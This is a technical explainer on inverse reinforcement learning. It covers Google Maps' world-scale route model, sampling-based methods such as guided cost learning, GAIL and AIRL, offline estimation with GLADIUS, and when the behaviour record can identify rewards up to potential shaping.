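The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate model for each, so that many processors could work at once. Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that each region had to be at least as large as a metropolitan area to contain all the reasonable routes for each trip. The models didn't always work well outside their own regions. The Barcelona model was 9.1% less accurate in Syracuse than the local model, while the Syracuse model was only 0.2% less accurate in Barcelona.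 Barnes and colleagues attribute such losses to local preferences, although differences in the map data could also contribute.

They also compressed each region's graph. The software stored the roads out of each place in a table with one row per place and enough columns for the place with the most exits, so most rows were partly empty. The researchers split the places with the most exits into several places with fewer exits, which reduced the number of columns without changing the possible routes. They then merged any place with only one exit into the next one, since the driver has no choice there. Together these changes more than halved the table's size. In the test cities, training became 2.7 times as fast and accuracy hardly changed.

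Barnes and colleagues also improved the starting point for the backward pass. The original method starts with Z at zero everywhere except the destination, so information spreads across the map one road at a time. They started instead with the exponentiated score of the best route from each place, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. The best route is one of the terms in Z, so this starting value is always at least as close to the answer as the original one. In the three-route example, the main road contributes 0.0235 of the total 0.0469. The new starting point made training 16% faster with no loss of accuracy.

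The calculation also needs to store logarithms, because a route with a score of −1,000 has an exponentiated score of about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to distinguish from zero. The researchers tried a faster eigenvector method, but it had no version that worked with logarithms, and it gave meaningless values far from the destination. Solving the forward pass directly as a system of linear equations was faster on graphs of up to about 10,000 places but brought no benefit on larger ones.

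The most important change to the model itself was a limit on how far ahead it considers every route. *Receding Horizon Inverse Planning* (RHIP) applies the exponential formula to the next H steps and assumes that the driver takes the best route after that. RHIP is the same as MaxEnt IRL when H is unlimited, Ramachandran and Amir's action model when H = 1, and maximum-margin planning when H = 0 and the reward includes the margin. With H = 10, a turn gets extra probability for leading to several good routes only if those routes divide within the next ten steps.

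A horizon of ten steps gave the best accuracy of those tested, and training was 70% faster than with MaxEnt IRL. The researchers suggest that people may weigh all the nearby routes and plan the rest of the trip roughly.

Accuracy here means the share of trips for which the highest-scoring route exactly matches the route the person took. The table shows results from nine test cities, where the researchers compared the methods before training the worldwide model.

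| Method | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Hand-tuned baseline | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| MaxEnt IRL, linear reward | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Maximum margin, adjustment for each road | 48.5% | 52.3% |
| Action model, network and road adjustments | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| MaxEnt IRL, network and road adjustments | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| RHIP, network and road adjustments | 50.3% | 55.6% |

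The hand-tuned baseline is the fastest route with penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For cars, the best method improved on it by 7.6 percentage points. About 2.5 points came from learning a linear reward with MaxEnt IRL, another 4.9 from the richer reward, and only 0.2 from limiting the horizon. For two-wheelers, the action model did slightly better than MaxEnt IRL, whereas MaxEnt IRL did better for Pittsburgh's taxis.

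RHIP's gain in speed is much clearer than its gain in accuracy. Its accuracy lead over the next-best method is too small to support strong conclusions about how people plan. The p-values are 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers, both above the usual threshold of 0.05, although Barnes and colleagues consider them conservative because all the methods were tested on the same routes. RHIP brought no statistically significant improvement in the average overlap between predicted and actual routes, and it has an extra setting to tune.

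Worldwide, the final model matched 49.6% of car trips exactly, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned baseline, which is the 16% relative improvement mentioned earlier. The 24% improvement for two-wheelers was measured in the test cities because worldwide data weren't available.

Training with the full MaxEnt model sometimes produced sudden spikes in the loss. These tended to occur when rewards were close to zero, where the dominant eigenvalue can exceed 1. The researchers managed the spikes by starting from the hand-tuned baseline, choosing the update size carefully and stopping training early. RHIP with a finite horizon avoids the problem because it sums over routes for only a limited number of steps.

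The adjustments for individual roads often revealed mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a useful road as private because it had a gate, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the road anyway because the gate was almost never closed, and the model gave that segment a large positive reward. The researchers had required total rewards to be zero or negative, so the positive amount presumably cancelled a penalty in the baseline instead of making the gate attractive in itself. In Spokane, the map wrongly showed a road as open to cars, and the model learned a large negative reward for the segment blocked by posts.

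After training, using the model takes little computation. Google can calculate the reward of every road in advance, store the results and run an ordinary route search whenever someone asks for directions. A learned policy would need a separate table for each of 200 million possible destinations.

### Larger applications since

No later route-choice study appears to have exceeded this scale. Tran and colleagues, who searched the literature up to August 2026, still use Google Maps as their example of inverse planning on a very large network. Rawat and Rust, writing that month, know of no larger published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning.

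Researchers have also extended the method to problems with far more possible states than a road map. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a related method to fine-tune large language models on examples of text. Each action adds a word or part of a word, and the state is all the text so far. Different texts never lead to the same state, so dynamic programming can't combine them. Wulfmeier and colleagues instead adapted a method that learns the values of actions directly from the examples. It adds a term to ordinary next-word training that encourages the values of successive steps to be consistent, so there is no need to solve the whole planning problem after every update.

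## Estimating by sampling when exact calculation is impossible

A robot arm's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so two of its trajectories almost never pass through exactly the same state, and the backward pass cannot combine them. The analyst may also not know how the arm will respond to a command. But the analyst can usually run the arm, record the trajectories, and estimate Z from that sample.

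### Weighting the samples

Suppose the trajectories come from a sampler, which can be any procedure whose probability q(τ) of producing each trajectory the analyst can compute. Multiplying and dividing each term of Z by q(τ) gives

Z = Σ exp(score(τ)) = Σ q(τ) × exp(score(τ)) / q(τ).

Z is therefore the average, over the sampler's trajectories, of the weight w = exp(score)/q. With m samples, the estimates of Z and of the gradient are

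Z ≈ (w₁ + … + wₘ) / m,

∇L(θ) ≈ F − (w₁f(τ₁) + … + wₘf(τₘ)) / (w₁ + … + wₘ).

Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose a sampler picks each of the three routes to work with equal probability, and ten draws give the toll road three times, the main road three times and the scenic road four times. Each route's weight is three times its exponentiated score, which gives 0.0563 for the toll road, 0.0704 for the main road and 0.0141 for the scenic road. The estimate of Z is 0.0436, compared with a true value of 0.0469. The predicted averages are 13.2 minutes and 0.39 tolls, compared with exact values of 13 and 0.4.

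The estimate of Z is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average because the logarithm flattens as Z grows. The estimated likelihood therefore tends to be too high.

The analyst doesn't need to know how the environment behaves. Under the 2008 formula for random outcomes, the chance of each transition appears both in the trajectory's probability and in q(τ), so it cancels. Only the score and the sampler's action probabilities remain. However, using this formula brings back the bias towards lucky outcomes that gave the coin bet a probability of 0.91. Kang warns that this trajectory model differs from a model of someone who plans under uncertainty.

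### Why long trajectories ruin the estimate

The logarithm of a weight is a sum over steps:

ln w = Σ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − ln q(aₜ | sₜ)].

If the steps are roughly independent, their variances add up and the sum is approximately normal. Let its mean be μ and its variance v. The average weight is then exp(μ + v/2) and the average squared weight is exp(2μ + 2v). The effective sample size is the number of independent draws from the right distribution that would be about as informative as the weighted sample. It is approximately

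m × (average of w)² / (average of w²) = m × exp(−v).

If the log-weight gains a variance of 0.1 per step, 10,000 samples are worth the following.

| Steps | Variance of log-weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3,679 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,353 |
| 50 | 5 | 67 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.00002 |

At 100 steps, about half of Z comes from the best eight trajectories in every 10,000, and the standard error of the estimate is about 1.5 times Z. Reaching an effective sample size of 100 would take 2.2 million samples at 100 steps and 49 billion at 200 steps.

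An analyst can estimate the effective sample size from the weights as (Σw)²/Σw². A low value reliably indicates a poor sample, but the value may also be high when the sampler has missed all the best trajectories, because the weights of the trajectories it did draw may be fairly even.

A better sampler reduces the variance. If q(τ) equals exp(score)/Z, every weight equals Z and a single sample gives Z exactly, but that is the distribution the analyst is trying to learn.

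### Approximating around the demonstrations

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoided sampling by approximating the reward near each demonstration. Take a single continuous action, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. Suppose that at the demonstrated action the score has slope g and curves downwards at rate h. Near that point exp(score) is approximately a bell curve, whose area has a simple formula, so

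ln P(demonstration) ≈ ½ ln h − g²/(2h) − ½ ln 2π.

The likelihood is high when the demonstrated action is at a sharp peak of the score. For a whole trajectory, g becomes a list of slopes and h a matrix of curvatures. The result is exact if the score is quadratic in the actions.

The approximation ignores paths far from the demonstration. Suppose a walker passes to the left of a tree, although passing to the right would be equally good. The approximation counts only the paths on the left, so its estimate of Z is half the true value. Ignoring distant paths can be an advantage, because the walker's path only has to be better than similar paths, not every path in the park.

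The method suits smooth movements by people who may have overlooked a better alternative. However, it requires a known model of how the environment responds (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016, *Guided Cost Learning*). One sign of failure is that the score curves upwards at a demonstration, which makes the area under the approximation infinite. Another is that a planner finds a high-scoring movement far from anything the person did.

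### Sampling from a fixed baseline

Boularias, Kober and Peters published relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2011. The method uses a baseline policy as the reference distribution, so each trajectory's probability is proportional to its probability under the baseline times exp(score), as in the general version of the entropy derivation. The reward therefore describes how the expert's behaviour differs from the baseline. If the samples come from the baseline, the baseline's probabilities cancel and each sample's weight is exp(score).

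One batch of trajectories is enough for the whole fit, so an analyst can use an existing log of ordinary behaviour. The estimates converge to the right values as the batch grows, provided the baseline has some chance of doing anything the expert might do. But a baseline that moves a robot arm at random will almost never place a plate in a rack. In simulated tests by Finn and colleagues, giving the fixed-sampler methods more samples generally didn't improve their performance, because the extra ones came from the same poor distribution.

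### Training the sampler alongside the reward

Guided cost learning improves the sampler as the reward changes. Finn and colleagues wrote the method in terms of costs and used a neural network to compute them. It has four steps:

1. Start with a random controller or one that roughly follows the average demonstration.
2. Run the controller a few times and add the new trajectories to all the earlier ones.
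3. Use the weighted samples to estimate the gradient, and update the cost.
4. Adjust the controller to lower its average cost while keeping its entropy high, then return to the second step.

The controller that minimises average cost minus entropy is exp(score)/Z, so the fourth step moves the sampler towards the ideal one. The researchers limited how far the controller could change at each update, partly to keep it from overfitting to a poor early estimate of the cost.

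The samples come from many successive controllers, so each weight uses the average of those controllers' densities. The researchers also added the demonstrations to the samples. Without this step, the fit can keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations while the estimate of Z hardly changes, because no samples are near them. The estimated likelihood then rises without limit, as often happened in practice.

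In a test on a simulated point mass with a known distribution of trajectories, the method came close to the true mean and spread. Leaving out the weights gave about the right mean but too much spread, while leaving out the entropy term gave no spread.

The main experiments used a PR2 robot, which had to place a plate gently in a rack and pour almonds from one cup into another. People guided the arm by hand through 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task. The robot set the torque of seven joints 20 times a second for five seconds, so each trajectory had 100 steps. The robot also had to locate the target cup from camera images for the pouring task. The researchers also wrote a cost function for the plate task by hand, but the resulting movement was so aggressive that it cracked a plate.

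The table shows success rates. For pouring, this is the average share of the 15 almonds that reached the cup. The last column shows the success rates when the researchers kept the learned cost function but trained a new controller on it.

| Task and form of cost | Relative-entropy method | Guided cost learning | New controller, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
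| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simpler cost | 0% | 0% | not tested |

Guided cost learning used only 90 sampled trajectories for the plate task. For these to be as informative as even ten independent samples, the variance of the log-weight could grow by only about 0.02 per step, so the sampler had to be close to the target.

The pouring result shows that the method can learn a good controller but a poor cost function. The cost function was accurate only near the trajectories the controller had tried, and a new controller trained on it usually failed. Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost function in such cases. That is enough for pouring almonds, but it doesn't help someone who wants to learn the demonstrator's preferences.

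The weighted estimate of Z converges to the right value if the samplers cover all the relevant trajectories. Finn and colleagues did not prove that alternating between updating the cost and updating the controller converges, so training a new controller on the learned cost is an important test.

He, Han and colleagues (2026) used a simpler version of the same loop in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to infer fraudsters' rewards from their payment histories at Ant International. The reward was linear in features such as switching cards but keeping the same device after the payment system rejects a transaction. At each update, they compared the real continuation of a payment history with continuations generated by the current policy. They used plain averages instead of weighted ones, which gives the right gradient only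 if the policy has converged for the current reward.

The researchers used the policy to generate artificial fraud for training the company's detectors, which improved detection in offline and online tests. However, a simulator supplied the payment system's responses, so its errors could affect both the policy and the reward.

### A discriminator in place of the weights

Generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, train two models against each other. A generator produces samples, such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is p/(p + q), where p is the density of the real data and q is the density of the generator's samples.

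In inverse reinforcement learning, the demonstrations are the real data and the sampler is the generator. The analyst can compute q, so only p is unknown. Replacing p with the MaxEnt formula gives

D(τ) = (exp(score(τ))/Z) / (exp(score(τ))/Z + q(τ)).

The log odds that a trajectory is a demonstration are score(τ) − ln Z − ln q(τ). This is an ordinary classifier, with −ln Z as an adjustable constant. Training it on equal numbers of demonstrations and samples sets Z so that D averages one half over the combined set. The gradient for the reward weights is then

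∇L(θ) = F − Σ D(τ)f(τ) / Σ D(τ),

with both sums over the combined set. D has taken the place of the importance weights.

Suppose the sampler again chooses each of the three routes a third of the time. With the correct reward, D is 0.55 for the toll road, 0.60 for the main road and 0.23 for the scenic road. The scenic road is more common in the samples than in the demonstrations, so a scenic trip is more likely to be a sample.

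In their comparison of the two fields, Finn and colleagues proved that training this discriminator is equivalent to updating the cost in guided cost learning. They also showed that the generator's loss is its average cost minus its entropy, plus a constant, so training the generator is equivalent to updating the sampler in guided cost learning.

The discriminator's output D lies between zero and one, so no single trajectory can dominate the sum, as one can with raw weights. But a poor sampler can still stop the reward from improving, and a near-perfect discriminator is a sign of this. If the discriminator identifies every trajectory correctly, D is 1 for the demonstrations and 0 for the samples. The predicted averages then equal the demonstrations' own averages, so the gradient is zero.

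Because the analyst can compute q, the policy can also be fitted directly to the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues argue that adversarial training can work better when the policy is too simple to reproduce all the behaviour. Suppose half the demonstrations pass to the left of a tree and half to the right, but the policy can produce only a single bell curve of paths. Fitting it directly centres the curve on the tree, whereas adversarial training tends to centre it on one side. This produces paths that avoid the tree, but it makes the estimate of Z worse because the sampler never produces paths on the other side.

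### What GAIL and AIRL leave behind

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), published in 2016, uses an ordinary discriminator without the MaxEnt formula. It trains the policy to take actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. When training succeeds, the policy visits the same states and takes the same actions as often as the expert, and the discriminator's accuracy is no better than chance.

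GAIL produces a policy but no usable reward. At the end of training, the discriminator D is one half for every action, so its log odds are zero, and using them as a reward gives the all-zero reward again. As Finn and colleagues explain, users of GAIL then discard the discriminator.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, puts the policy's probability back into the discriminator but classifies single steps instead of whole trajectories:

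D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s)).

The analyst runs the current policy π, trains the discriminator to tell the policy's steps from the expert's, updates the policy using the discriminator's log odds as the reward, and repeats. These log odds are f − ln π(a | s), so the policy maximises f plus its own entropy.

Classifying single steps avoids weights that accumulate variance over the whole trajectory. Kang notes that the single-step classifier can't be derived exactly from the trajectory classifier, because the same step can occur at different times and after different histories. It is a substitute that leads to suitable updates for the reward and the policy.

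When training succeeds, D is again one half, which now implies that f equals ln π(a | s). The table shows the result for the three routes to work, where the main and scenic roads share their first eight minutes.

| Choice | Driver's probability | True reward | AIRL's f | GAIL's log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toll road from home | 40% | −3.98 | −0.92 | 0 |
| Shared road from home | 60% | −2.14 | −0.51 | 0 |
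| Main road at the fork | 83% | −1.61 | −0.18 | 0 |
| Scenic road at the fork | 17% | −3.22 | −1.79 | 0 |

AIRL's f is informative, but it is only the logarithm of the driver's choice probabilities, which an analyst could also estimate by counting. It combines the immediate reward with the change in soft value. To separate them, Fu and colleagues gave f the form

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

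where g is meant to be the reward and h the soft value. Kang shows that g can be trusted as a reward only under strict conditions, including predictable outcomes and a true reward that depends only on the state. He is also the lead author of a competing method, but this result is mathematical and doesn't depend on his own experiments.

These limitations matter less to an engineer who mainly wants a controller. In *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lin, Chen and colleagues used AIRL to learn controllers for a chemical reactor and a bioreactor from past operating data. They added a variable for the plant's operating mode so that one controller could adapt to several modes.

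For both methods, these results are guaranteed only if training reaches equilibrium. A discriminator that performs at chance doesn't prove that training has done so, because a discriminator that is too simple will also perform at chance. The analyst should also compare the policy's behaviour with demonstrations kept out of training and, for AIRL, train a new policy on g alone.

### Learning from a fixed record

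Sometimes the analyst can't try out a policy. An economist studying when a bus company replaced its engines has only a record of past states, actions and next states. One option is to estimate the transition probabilities from the record and use them as a simulator. Zeng and colleagues did this in 2023 with offline maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning. They proved that the method reaches the best solution if the reward is linear. However, estimating the transitions becomes much harder as the number of state variables grows.

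Methods that learn values directly from the record don't need transition probabilities, and Rawat and Rust consider them a promising link between economics and machine learning. The values must still satisfy the soft-value recursion, in which Q(s, a) equals the reward plus γ times the average of V(s′). But the record usually contains only one next state for each state and action. If V at that one state is used in place of the average, the squared difference between the two sides of the recursion is, on average, too large by γ² times the variance of V(s′).

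In the coin bet, the next state is worth +4 or −4, so the correct value of betting is zero. With no discounting, the squared mismatch is 16 whichever way the coin lands, even though the value is right. More data doesn't remove this mismatch, and minimising it would distort the values of winning and losing by bringing them closer together.

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, corrected this with a method named GLADIUS. It requires an anchor, an action in each state whose reward the analyst already knows, such as replacing an engine at a known price. One neural network learns Q and a second learns ζ(s, a), the average of V(s′) after each action. For each recorded step, the loss for Q is

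−ln P(a | s) + [a is the anchor] × { (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))² − γ²(V(s′) − ζ(s, a))² },

where the square bracket is 1 for the anchor and 0 otherwise. The first term fits the recorded choices, which reveal only the differences between the values of actions in the same state. The anchor fixes their level. The last term removes the extra variance, which is 16 in the coin example. Training alternates between the two networks, and the reward is then Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a).

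Kang and colleagues proved that this training converges to the correct values even though the loss isn't convex. The proof assumes that the expert chooses as the MaxEnt model describes, that the anchor rewards are right and that the network can represent the correct values. It also requires a technical condition, which sufficiently wide networks satisfy with high probability. The statistical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded steps. The guarantee covers only states that the expert visits.

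One test of GLADIUS used a simulated version of the bus problem. Maintenance costs rise with mileage, a replacement costs 5, and the record covers 100 periods for each bus. The table shows the average percentage error in the inferred rewards. Rust's nested fixed-point method had the advantage of being given the true transition probabilities and the linear form of the reward.

| Buses | GLADIUS | Rust's method | IQ-Learn | Cloning |
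|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.44% | 3.62% | 114% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.52% | 0.71% | 113% | 72% |
| 5,000 | 0.12% | 0.40% | 119% | 46% |

IQ-Learn, a popular method from 2021, also learns Q directly, but its values don't have to satisfy the recursion. Its errors exceed 100%, so guessing zero for every reward would have been more accurate.

GLADIUS outperformed Rust's method partly because of where the researchers measured the errors. Most of the recorded buses had low mileage, where GLADIUS was very accurate. At a mileage of 10, which never occurred in a record of 1,000 buses, it estimated a maintenance reward of −9.36 instead of −10, while Rust's method estimated −10.12. The average error can therefore be low even when errors in rarely visited states are larger. Adding irrelevant variables to the state also reduced accuracy, although 100 of them raised the error only to about 11%.

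Kang and colleagues argue that someone who only wants to copy behaviour should use cloning, which solves an easier problem. Their own tests partly support this. In a simulated moon landing, GLADIUS scored slightly higher than cloning with one or three demonstrations and lower with seven. The two tied at balancing a pole, and cloning was slightly better at swinging up a jointed arm.

GLADIUS assumes a finite list of actions, which doesn't suit a robot arm. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for continuous actions that also learns from fixed data. It starts with a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into expert-like actions. The network learns how ln π(a | s) changes with the action. In the MaxEnt model, ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and V(s) doesn't depend on the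 action, so ln π and Q have the same slope with respect to the action. The analyst can therefore learn how Q varies between actions without calculating Z.

The method then estimates V by averaging exp(Q) over actions from a reference policy. This is importance sampling again, but for one action at a time, so the variance doesn't build up over the trajectory. Next it estimates a correction for each state, since the slopes don't determine the overall level of Q, and then calculates the reward from Q and V. Each network is trained once, without alternating between reward and policy.

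In tests that included mazes, a simulated kitchen and a robot hand, training was two to three times as fast as with the fastest alternatives in most settings. The inferred rewards were at least as good as those of the best existing methods. However, the method needs a second set of trajectories from the reference policy. Its derivation also assumes that the expert follows the MaxEnt model and that the diffusion policy has learned the slopes accurately. If the demonstrations cover only a narrow range of actions, the slopes and rewards outside that range are extrapolations.

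## Checking which rewards the behaviour can tell apart

Several of these methods needed an extra assumption before they could return a reward. For example, GLADIUS needed an action with a known reward, and AIRL needed a reward that depends only on the state. A longer record of behaviour would not have removed this need. Suppose people choose exactly as the maximum-entropy model describes, and the record is so long that the analyst knows the probability of every action in every state. The reward is identifiable if only one reward could have produced those probabilities, ignoring changes that never affect behaviour, such as adding the same constant to every step of a process that never ends.

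Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximum entropy resolves only one of two ambiguities. It selects one distribution over trajectories from the many that match the same feature averages, but it gives no basis for choosing among the many rewards that produce that distribution.

### The scale of the reward

Suppose someone chooses the first of two options 80% of the time. The formula then gives

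β × (difference in reward) = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39,

so the difference is 1.39/β. It is 2.77 if the inverse temperature β is 0.5, and 0.69 if β is 2. More choices between the same options only measure the 1.39 more precisely.

Prices can supply a unit of reward. If a $1 surcharge on the first option reduces its share from 80% to 60%, the log odds of choosing it fall from 1.39 to 0.41. A dollar is therefore worth 0.98/β, and the first option's original advantage was worth about $1.41. This is enough for many predictions, provided people choose as carefully in the new situation as in the old one, but not for comparing two people, who may differ in how carefully they choose.

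The results below take β as known, and the examples set it to 1.

### Potential shaping

Even with the scale fixed, the recorded behaviour is not enough to determine the rewards. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to one. A map with 1,000 junctions and three roads out of each has 3,000 rewards and 2,000 independent probabilities, which leaves 1,000 numbers undetermined, one per junction.

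To see what these numbers are, choose any number h(s) for each state, called its potential, and define a new reward:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

The soft values under the new reward are V′(s) = V(s) − h(s). Substituting them into the recursion gives

Q′(s, a) = r′(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) (V(s′) − h(s′)) = Q(s, a) − h(s).

The Q-value of every action in state s falls by h(s), so V′(s) = V(s) − h(s). The policy is unchanged because exp(Q′ − V′) = exp(Q − V). Ng, Harada and Russell described this transformation, called potential shaping, in 1999. On a road map without discounting, a driver gains h on reaching a junction and loses it on leaving. The total reward for a trip therefore changes by h(destination) − h(start), which is the same for every route between those two points.

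Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that in a single environment these are the only rewards that fit. For any function v, exactly one reward produces both the observed policy and v as its soft value:

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Setting v to zero everywhere gives r(s, a) = ln π(a | s), so the logarithm of the policy is a reward that fits perfectly. The exponentials of these rewards sum to one in every state, so every soft value is zero and the model reproduces the policy. Someone with this reward would never need to look ahead, because the reward for each action already accounts for what the action led to in the original environment.

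*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. The reward is also undetermined for anything the expert has no chance of doing.

### When the bus changes its route

This ambiguity in the rewards doesn't matter while the environment stays the same. Suppose a commuter can either take a direct road to work or take a bus to a depot and walk from there. The true rewards are −4 for the road, −2 for the bus and −2 for the walk. Both routes total −4, so the commuter takes each one half the time. Giving the depot a potential of 3 changes the bus to +1 and the walk to −5. Their total is still −4, so the commuter's behaviour doesn't change.

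The table shows what each reward predicts after three changes. In the first, the fare rises by an amount worth 1. In the second, the bus goes to another stop, and the walk from there is also worth −2. In the third, the bus goes all the way to work.

| Reward | Bus | Walk from depot | Road | Bus use today | Higher fare | Other stop | All the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −2 | −2 | −4 | 50% | 27% | 50% | 88% |
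| Alternative | +1 | −5 | −4 | 50% | 27% | 95% | 99% |
| Logarithm of policy | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | 50% | 27% | 50% | 50% |

When the bus goes to the other stop, the commuter in the second row still gets the +1 for the bus but avoids the −5 that used to follow it. The bus trip now scores −1 and the road −4, so the predicted share of trips by bus is 95%. But the record gives no reason to prefer a potential of 3 at the depot to any other number. With a potential of h, the predicted share is 1/(1 + exp(−h)), which can be anything between 0 and 100%.

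The logarithm of the policy fails in a different way. It gives the walk from either stop a reward of zero, since there is only one route, and it still predicts 50% when the bus becomes much more convenient. It predicts correctly for the other stop only because that stop happens to be as good as the depot.

The prediction also depends on whether the analyst assigns the extra 3 to boarding the bus or to arriving at the depot. If it is for arriving at the depot, it disappears when the route changes, and the prediction is 50% again. The analyst can't tell from today's record which assignment is right, because everyone who boards the bus arrives at the depot.

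All three rewards give the same prediction for the higher fare. The increase lowers the reward for the bus by the same amount in each row and does not change any destination, so the rewards still differ only by potential shaping. Rawat and Rust cite research showing that whole classes of predictions about new policies are similarly reliable, even when the reward is only partly known.

### Restricting the features

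The simplest remedy is to allow fewer rewards. Suppose the bus ride and the walk take 20 minutes each, the road takes 40, and the reward is a single weight times minutes. The alternative reward is then impossible, because it gives the bus ride and the walk different rewards even though they take the same time.

However, both ways to work take 40 minutes, so the commuter would choose each half the time whatever the weight on travel time. The analyst can use the record to rule out the alternative, but not to estimate how much the commuter dislikes each minute of travel. That estimate requires trips whose possible routes take different amounts of time.

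This remedy assumes that the features include everything the commuter cares about, and it weakens as the model becomes more flexible. In the Google Maps model, for example, you can raise the adjustment by 1 for every road into a junction and lower it by 1 for every road out without changing any prediction on the existing map. The route data alone therefore can't determine the adjustments. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restricts the reward more generally, by favouring rewards that are sparse (mostly zero) or low-rank (built from a few patterns).

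### An action of known reward

Economists use the same kind of anchor as GLADIUS, and Kang traces the idea to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Write a* for the action with the known reward in each state. Since ln π(a* | s) = Q(s, a*) − V(s),

V(s) = r(s, a*) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) − ln π(a* | s).

This gives one linear equation per state, which is enough to find V at every state when γ is below one. The formula that Cao and colleagues proved then gives all the other rewards.

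Suppose the analyst knows that the commuter's reward is −2 for the walk and −4 for the road. The soft value is then −2 at the depot and −4 − ln 0.5, or −3.31, at home. The reward for the bus is therefore ln 0.5 − 3.31 + 2 = −2, which is the correct value.

If the analyst wrongly assumes that the walk has a reward of zero, the same calculation gives the bus a reward of −4. The model still fits perfectly, but it predicts that only half of trips will use a bus that goes all the way to work, when the correct figure is 88%. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous".

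They describe a more convincing use of it by Lee and colleagues (2026), who applied AIRL to people reading serialised fiction. Readers can always quit, and the researchers set the reward for quitting and for everything after it to zero. This let them separate enjoyment of the current chapter from anticipation of later ones, and they used the result to compare ways of charging for chapters. Even here, the value of quitting depends on what else the reader could be doing, so if that varies with the time of day, the inferred reward for reading will too.

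### Observing two environments

An analyst may instead observe behaviour driven by the same preferences in two environments. Each environment has its own set of rewards that fit the behaviour, and the true reward must belong to both sets. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if their transition probabilities or discount factors differ sufficiently.

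*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains how this can fail. If one set of potentials in the first environment and another in the second produce the same new reward, no record of behaviour from the two environments can rule that reward out.

Suppose the analyst also watches the commuter after the bus moves to the other stop, and again finds 50% bus use. This rules out the alternative with a walk of −2 from the new stop. But a reward of +1 for the bus and −5 for the walk from either stop still fits both sets of observations, because every bus trip still includes a walk. Observing the commuter when the bus goes all the way to work separates the two rewards, because 88% bus use then shows that the bus is better than the road by 2. If the road is worth −4, the bus is worth −2, and so is each walk.

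For larger problems, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) supplies a test. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities, with a row for each state and action and a column for each next state. Let E be a matrix of the same shape with a 1 in the column of the row's own state and zeros elsewhere. If h is the list of potentials, (E − γP)h is the change they make to the reward, apart from its sign. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if

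rank[E − γP₁, E − γP₂] = 2|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states and the subscripts refer to the two environments. The rank can't be any higher, because constant potentials have the same effect in both.

The two records must reflect the same reward. This is plausible for one commuter before and after a timetable change. It is less plausible for drivers in two cities, as the Google Maps study suggested. If their preferences differ, the analyst may find no reward that fits both records, or may find one that matches nobody's actual preferences.

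*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers an analyst who can choose the environments but does not assume the exponential choice model. Cao and colleagues note that the reward can then be identified only up to a scale factor and an additive constant. With the exponential model, the scale can be identified only because β is taken as known.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

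AIRL relies on a different restriction, that the reward depends only on the state and not on the action. If two such rewards produce the same policy, they must differ by potential shaping, so the difference γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s) can't depend on the action a. If each action has a single outcome, every state that can follow s must then have the same potential h.

Fu and colleagues call two states linked if both can follow the same state in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them. If all states are linked, they all have the same potential and the two rewards differ only by a constant. A state-only reward that fits in one environment then gives the right policy in every other. Fu and colleagues also proved a converse. If the true reward depends only on the state, any reward that gives the right policy in every environment must also depend only on the state.

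Cao and colleagues found that the theorem's condition doesn't spell out the role of actions and can be too weak. If the only action may lead to any state, all states are linked, but the person never makes a choice, so the record contains no information about the reward. They showed that linking is exactly the right condition if each action in a state has only one possible outcome, or if each state offers as many independent actions as there are possible next states.

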